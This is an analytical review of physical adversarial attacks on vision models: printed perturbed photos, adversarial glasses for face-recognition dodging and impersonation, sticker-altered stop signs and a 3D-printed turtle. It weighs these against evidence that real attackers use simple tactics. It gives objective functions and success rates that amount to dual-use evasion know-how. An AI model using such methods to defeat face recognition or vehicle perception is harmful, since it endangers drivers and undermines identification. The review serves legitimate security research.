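They printed original and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a hand-held phone. They used normal indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page, but deliberately did not control the exact angle, distance or lighting. Software used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photo and cut out each picture. They then gave the pictures to Inception v3, the network they had made the perturbations for. They tested each combination of attack and ε on 102 randomly chosen images.

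They measured the damage with a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the network classifies correctly again after some transformation T:

d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′)) · C(T(x′)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x′))

C is 1 if the network's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The denominator counts the images the network got right before the attack and wrong after it, and the numerator counts those it gets right again in the photo. If an attack fools the network on 60 images and photography restores the correct label on 15 of them, d is 25%.

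| Attack | ε | Accuracy, originals photographed | Accuracy, altered files | Accuracy, altered images photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| One step (FGSM) | 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
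| Many steps away from the correct class | 2 | 70.7% | 28.4% | 62.6% | 71.7% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 2 | 71.6% | 20.6% | 68.6% | 82.1% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. The least-likely-class method was by far the strongest on digital files, but at ε = 16, photographs of its printed images lowered the network's accuracy by only 11 percentage points compared with photographs of the originals. For FGSM, the drop was 43 points.

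Kurakin and colleagues explain this by the kind of perturbation each attack makes. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, while attacks with many steps find finer patterns that depend on exact combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing do not preserve. A separate test on 1,000 images fits this explanation. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from FGSM and the basic iterative method, and fewer than 20% of those from the least-likely-class method. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the examples from the many-step attacks.

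In a second version of the experiment, the attacker used only photographs for which the network gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence. This helped FGSM, whose destruction rate at ε = 16 fell to 5.1%. The rate rose for the many-step attacks, from 40.4% to 60.0% for one and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the other. Biggio and Roli had advised attackers to aim for the most confident error they can get, but a confident error is of little use if it depends on details that the camera loses.

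The samples were small, and the same network's accuracy on the unaltered files ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% across them. The destruction rate counts an attack as destroyed only if the network labels the photo correctly. If the network labels a dog "airplane" in the file and names the wrong breed of dog in the photo, the attack still counts as having survived. One of the attacks aimed for a chosen label, but the published results measure only whether it caused any error.

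### Glasses for hiding and for impersonation

Later in 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested both goals on face recognition in *Accessorize to a Crime*. They called avoiding recognition "dodging" and passing for a chosen person "impersonation". When the attack could alter the whole face in a digital image, it always succeeded, changing each pixel by an average of 1.7. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so nobody could have put such a faint pattern on a real face.

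They therefore confined the changes to a pair of glasses frames, which covered about 6% of the image, and allowed strong colours there. To impersonate a person t, the attack minimises

Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over many photographs x of the wearer, so that one pattern works despite small changes in pose and expression. TV penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera captures badly, and NPS penalises colours the printer cannot produce. κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these penalties. For dodging, the attack instead raises the loss for the wearer's own identity.

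Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents to print. They attacked two networks trained to recognise them, one among 10 people and the other among 143. The targets were chosen at random.

| Wearer | People the network knows | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | 88% | 48% |
| B | 10 | 97% | 88% | 75% |
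| C | 10 | 80% | 16% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, dodging succeeded in 96% of the images and impersonation in 68%. The impersonation average comes from only six pairs of wearer and target, so it depends heavily on the particular targets. Dodging was difficult only for wearer C on the smaller network, where the normal frames never worked and he needed larger ones. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network associated glasses with him because he was the only person who wore them in its training photographs.

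Operators of such systems often accept an identity only if its probability exceeds a threshold, and the last column applies this rule with a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90. The threshold lowered the average for impersonation to 54%. It gives no protection against dodging, because the wearer also goes unrecognised when the system rejects the most probable identity.

The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, using only digital images and without access to its model. Randomly coloured glasses immediately caused errors on several images, so the researchers concentrated on impersonation. Their search used only the service's three highest-ranked names and its confidence in each. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries.

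### Stop signs

Road signs are a harder test because a car sees them from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, optimised each perturbation over photographs of a sign taken under varying conditions, along with cropped, brightened and distorted copies. They confined the changes to the sign itself and shaped some of them like graffiti, which drivers are used to seeing. They attacked two sign classifiers they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one mostly on German signs.

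Most of the tests used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. The researchers mainly reported how often the classifier gave the sign they had chosen, but the labels they published for each position also show how often it gave any wrong sign:

| Change to the sign | Classifier | Chosen sign | Chosen sign seen | Any wrong sign seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | American | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
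| Graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign | American | Speed Limit 45 | 67% | 73% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | American | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Altered arrow on a right-turn sign | American | Stop | 73% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | German | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87% |

They also filmed the stop signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The American classifier gave the chosen speed limit in 100% of the frames with the poster and 84.8% of those with the abstract stickers. The German classifier gave the chosen speed limit in 87.5% of the frames with the stickers made for it.

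The researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, the abstract stickers produced the chosen sign 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They caused an error of any kind 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Random cropping therefore reduced the rate of chosen errors more than the overall error rate, much as moving to another model does. Eykholt and colleagues point out that any misread stop sign is a safety risk, so an attacker who only wants to cause a crash may not need the classifier to read the stop sign as a speed limit.

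### Do distance and angle undo the attack?

A car's camera captures a wide scene rather than a cropped sign, so the car uses a detector, which finds the sign, draws a box around it and labels the box. Jiajun Lu and three co-authors had filmed altered stop signs outdoors for *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) and found that a detector recognised them nearly as well as ordinary ones. After the graffiti experiment appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from that experiment in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

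They argued that close cropping followed by resizing removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the earlier success was little evidence of how either affects an attack. A detector's boxes are also never quite centred on the object, so a pattern has to work in many positions within the box. Detectors also use more detail than the sign classifiers, which received 32 by 32 pixel images, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels.

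This was a fair objection to the experiment, but it did not show that detectors are safe, as Lu and colleagues said. Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) fooled both detectors, including with physical objects, but needed large perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their method to YOLO. Tracking an object from one video frame to the next gives a driving system further protection. According to *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), tracking makes attacks harder but does not stop carefully made ones.

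Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the viewing angle directly. They made the range of possible views part of the search:

maximise the average over views v of [ log P(target | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x)) ]

Here v turns the object's surface pattern into a picture from one angle, with its own distance, lighting and camera noise. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original in each view, and λ sets its weight. The logarithm heavily penalises patterns that give the target a very low probability in some views. For example, a pattern that gives the target a probability of 0.99 from the front but 0.01 from two other sides has an average logarithm of −3.07, which is much worse than the −0.51 for a pattern that gives 0.6 from all three.

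"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tested a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, each designed to be classified as a randomly chosen target, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. The test used 100 photographs of each object, taken from many sides. Inception v3 had recognised unaltered prints every time.

| Object | Chosen class | Other wrong class | Correct class |
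|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The attacks again caused an error more often than they caused the chosen one, with rates of 98% and 82% for the turtle and 90% and 59% for the baseball. Many of the other errors were close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and the baseball often became "coffee" or "bakery". An attacker who wants the turtle to look like some kind of weapon would therefore succeed more than 82% of the time.

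Changing the viewing angle therefore does not defeat these attacks if the attacker plans for it. The evidence on distance is weaker, because the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3 units, and a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. Athalye and colleagues had full knowledge of a standard research classifier and did not test a deployed product, so their evidence is narrower than their claim to have shown "conclusively" that adversarial examples are a practical concern for real-world systems.

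### Who needs an invisible change?

The physical attacks were mostly visible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked whether real attackers ever need changes that nobody can see. They looked for a product or service where an attacker would have to start from a given input and make only undetectable changes, and found no convincing example. Subtle changes can still help an attacker deny what happened or avoid discovery for longer.

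Their best-known example is the stop sign. Someone who wants cars to miss it can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. For speed cameras, they point out that a spray meant to overexpose photographs of a number plate would also defeat a human reviewer, unlike a plate that only a machine misreads. Similarly, they argue that if a guard stands at the door, an impostor is better off with a disguise that also fools the guard than with the glasses.

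Gilmer and colleagues propose describing attackers by what they must preserve. A person who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border. A malware author has to keep the program working but can change everything else. Someone with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. Attackers also need different errors. The pirate succeeds if the system fails to match the stream to the protected video, while the phone thief needs the system to recognize one particular person. Someone at an automatic door may need to pass for any one of the people on a list, a goal between these two.

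They also tested how well a defence against small changes works when the attacker can make large ones. They took the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists most changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image, which requires no knowledge of the network, caused an error after a median of six attempts. An attacker may not need to alter anything, because every model misclassifies some ordinary inputs. A defence that makes these errors more common makes it easier to attack with unaltered inputs.

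Ian Goodfellow, who introduced FGSM, was a co-author of this critique but disagreed with parts of it. He argued that studying small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals how networks fail, whether or not any attacker uses such changes. The limit on the norm of the changes was meant to create a toy problem that is easy to score, because nobody has to label the altered images.

The test is worth running because a network that calls a panda a gibbon after an invisible change has failed at its task, whether or not anyone exploits the failure. But this does not support the claim, common in papers on defences, that a higher score on the test makes a product more secure. The critique, which Goodfellow co-wrote, also notes that the best solutions to the toy problem had been trained on it directly and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

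### What attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to examine by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training set. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

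Such attackers also face more than one model. Facebook's spam detection has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attempts, including attacks that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep networks in the last layers. The system also responds with a delay, so a spammer has trouble telling which change affected the result.

In a 2021 anti-phishing contest, participants had to evade a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of human effort. Yet Apruzzese and colleagues found that only three of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021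 gave any cost in dollars.

This evidence doesn't fully support the title of their paper. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, whereas a good gradient attack would make the detector confidently label a page harmless, which would keep that page out of the sample. A public database also omits attacks that nobody noticed or reported. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their more modest claim, that attackers mostly get by with simple tactics, has much better support.

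| Case | Who did it | Error the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words and text in pictures to pass spam filters | Real spammers | "Legitimate", the only wrong label |
| Cropped or refilmed video to avoid copyright matching | Real pirates | Any failure to match |
| Phishing pages that left a company's detector unsure | Real phishers | "Harmless", the only wrong label |
| Odd objects shown to "Not Hotdog", a phone app that looks for hot dogs | App users, for fun | The only wrong label |
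| Printed photographs | Researchers | Any |
| Glasses | Researchers | Any for dodging, one person for impersonation |
| Altered road signs | Researchers | A chosen sign, though any misreading is dangerous |
| 3D-printed turtle and baseball | Researchers | A chosen class |

None of the documented attacks in the table required the attacker to choose among many wrong labels. The evidence that attackers can choose a particular wrong label comes from researchers.

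More recent work on deployed systems has not changed this picture much. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack on a detector in use, but acknowledges that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep the best. The malware only has to pass as something harmless. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023) similarly tests the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, after Google had added a neural network that examines images. For network intrusion, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it relies on earlier work and adds no new incident data. Yan and Yin's *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) still calls adversarial examples a huge risk,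 but the attacks on signs and detectors described above were all researchers' tests.

Some people want to evade face recognition to protect their privacy. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) adds artificial make-up to photographs and argues that such tools should aim for dodging rather than impersonation, which could shift blame to a real person. The paper also reports that earlier tools built for impersonation protected privacy only weakly. This is consistent with the rule that reaching a chosen class always causes an error, because the rule assumes that a system gives one label per image. A system that reports every stored face above some level of similarity can match a photograph to both the target and the person it shows.

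### When robustness is worth its price

If attacks of this kind are rare, a defence that costs accuracy may do more harm than good. In 2025 Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compared the two costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when

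p · A > z

When ordinary accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model is worthwhile only if it loses no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison lost 7.6 points on average, so they would be worthwhile only if at least about 8% of inputs were attacks. Goodfellow mentioned a similar calculation in 2018, in which one defence was worthwhile only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

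The answer depends heavily on how much an attack costs the victim. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as expensive as an ordinary one, the 8% falls to about 0.9%. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan. An honest borrower who should have been refused may still repay, but a fraudster moves the money out of reach. They advise most companies to change the system around the model before paying for a robust one, though they value laboratory research on small changes for other reasons. Their formula also overstates the benefit of robust models, since attacks still succeed on many images against even the best ones.
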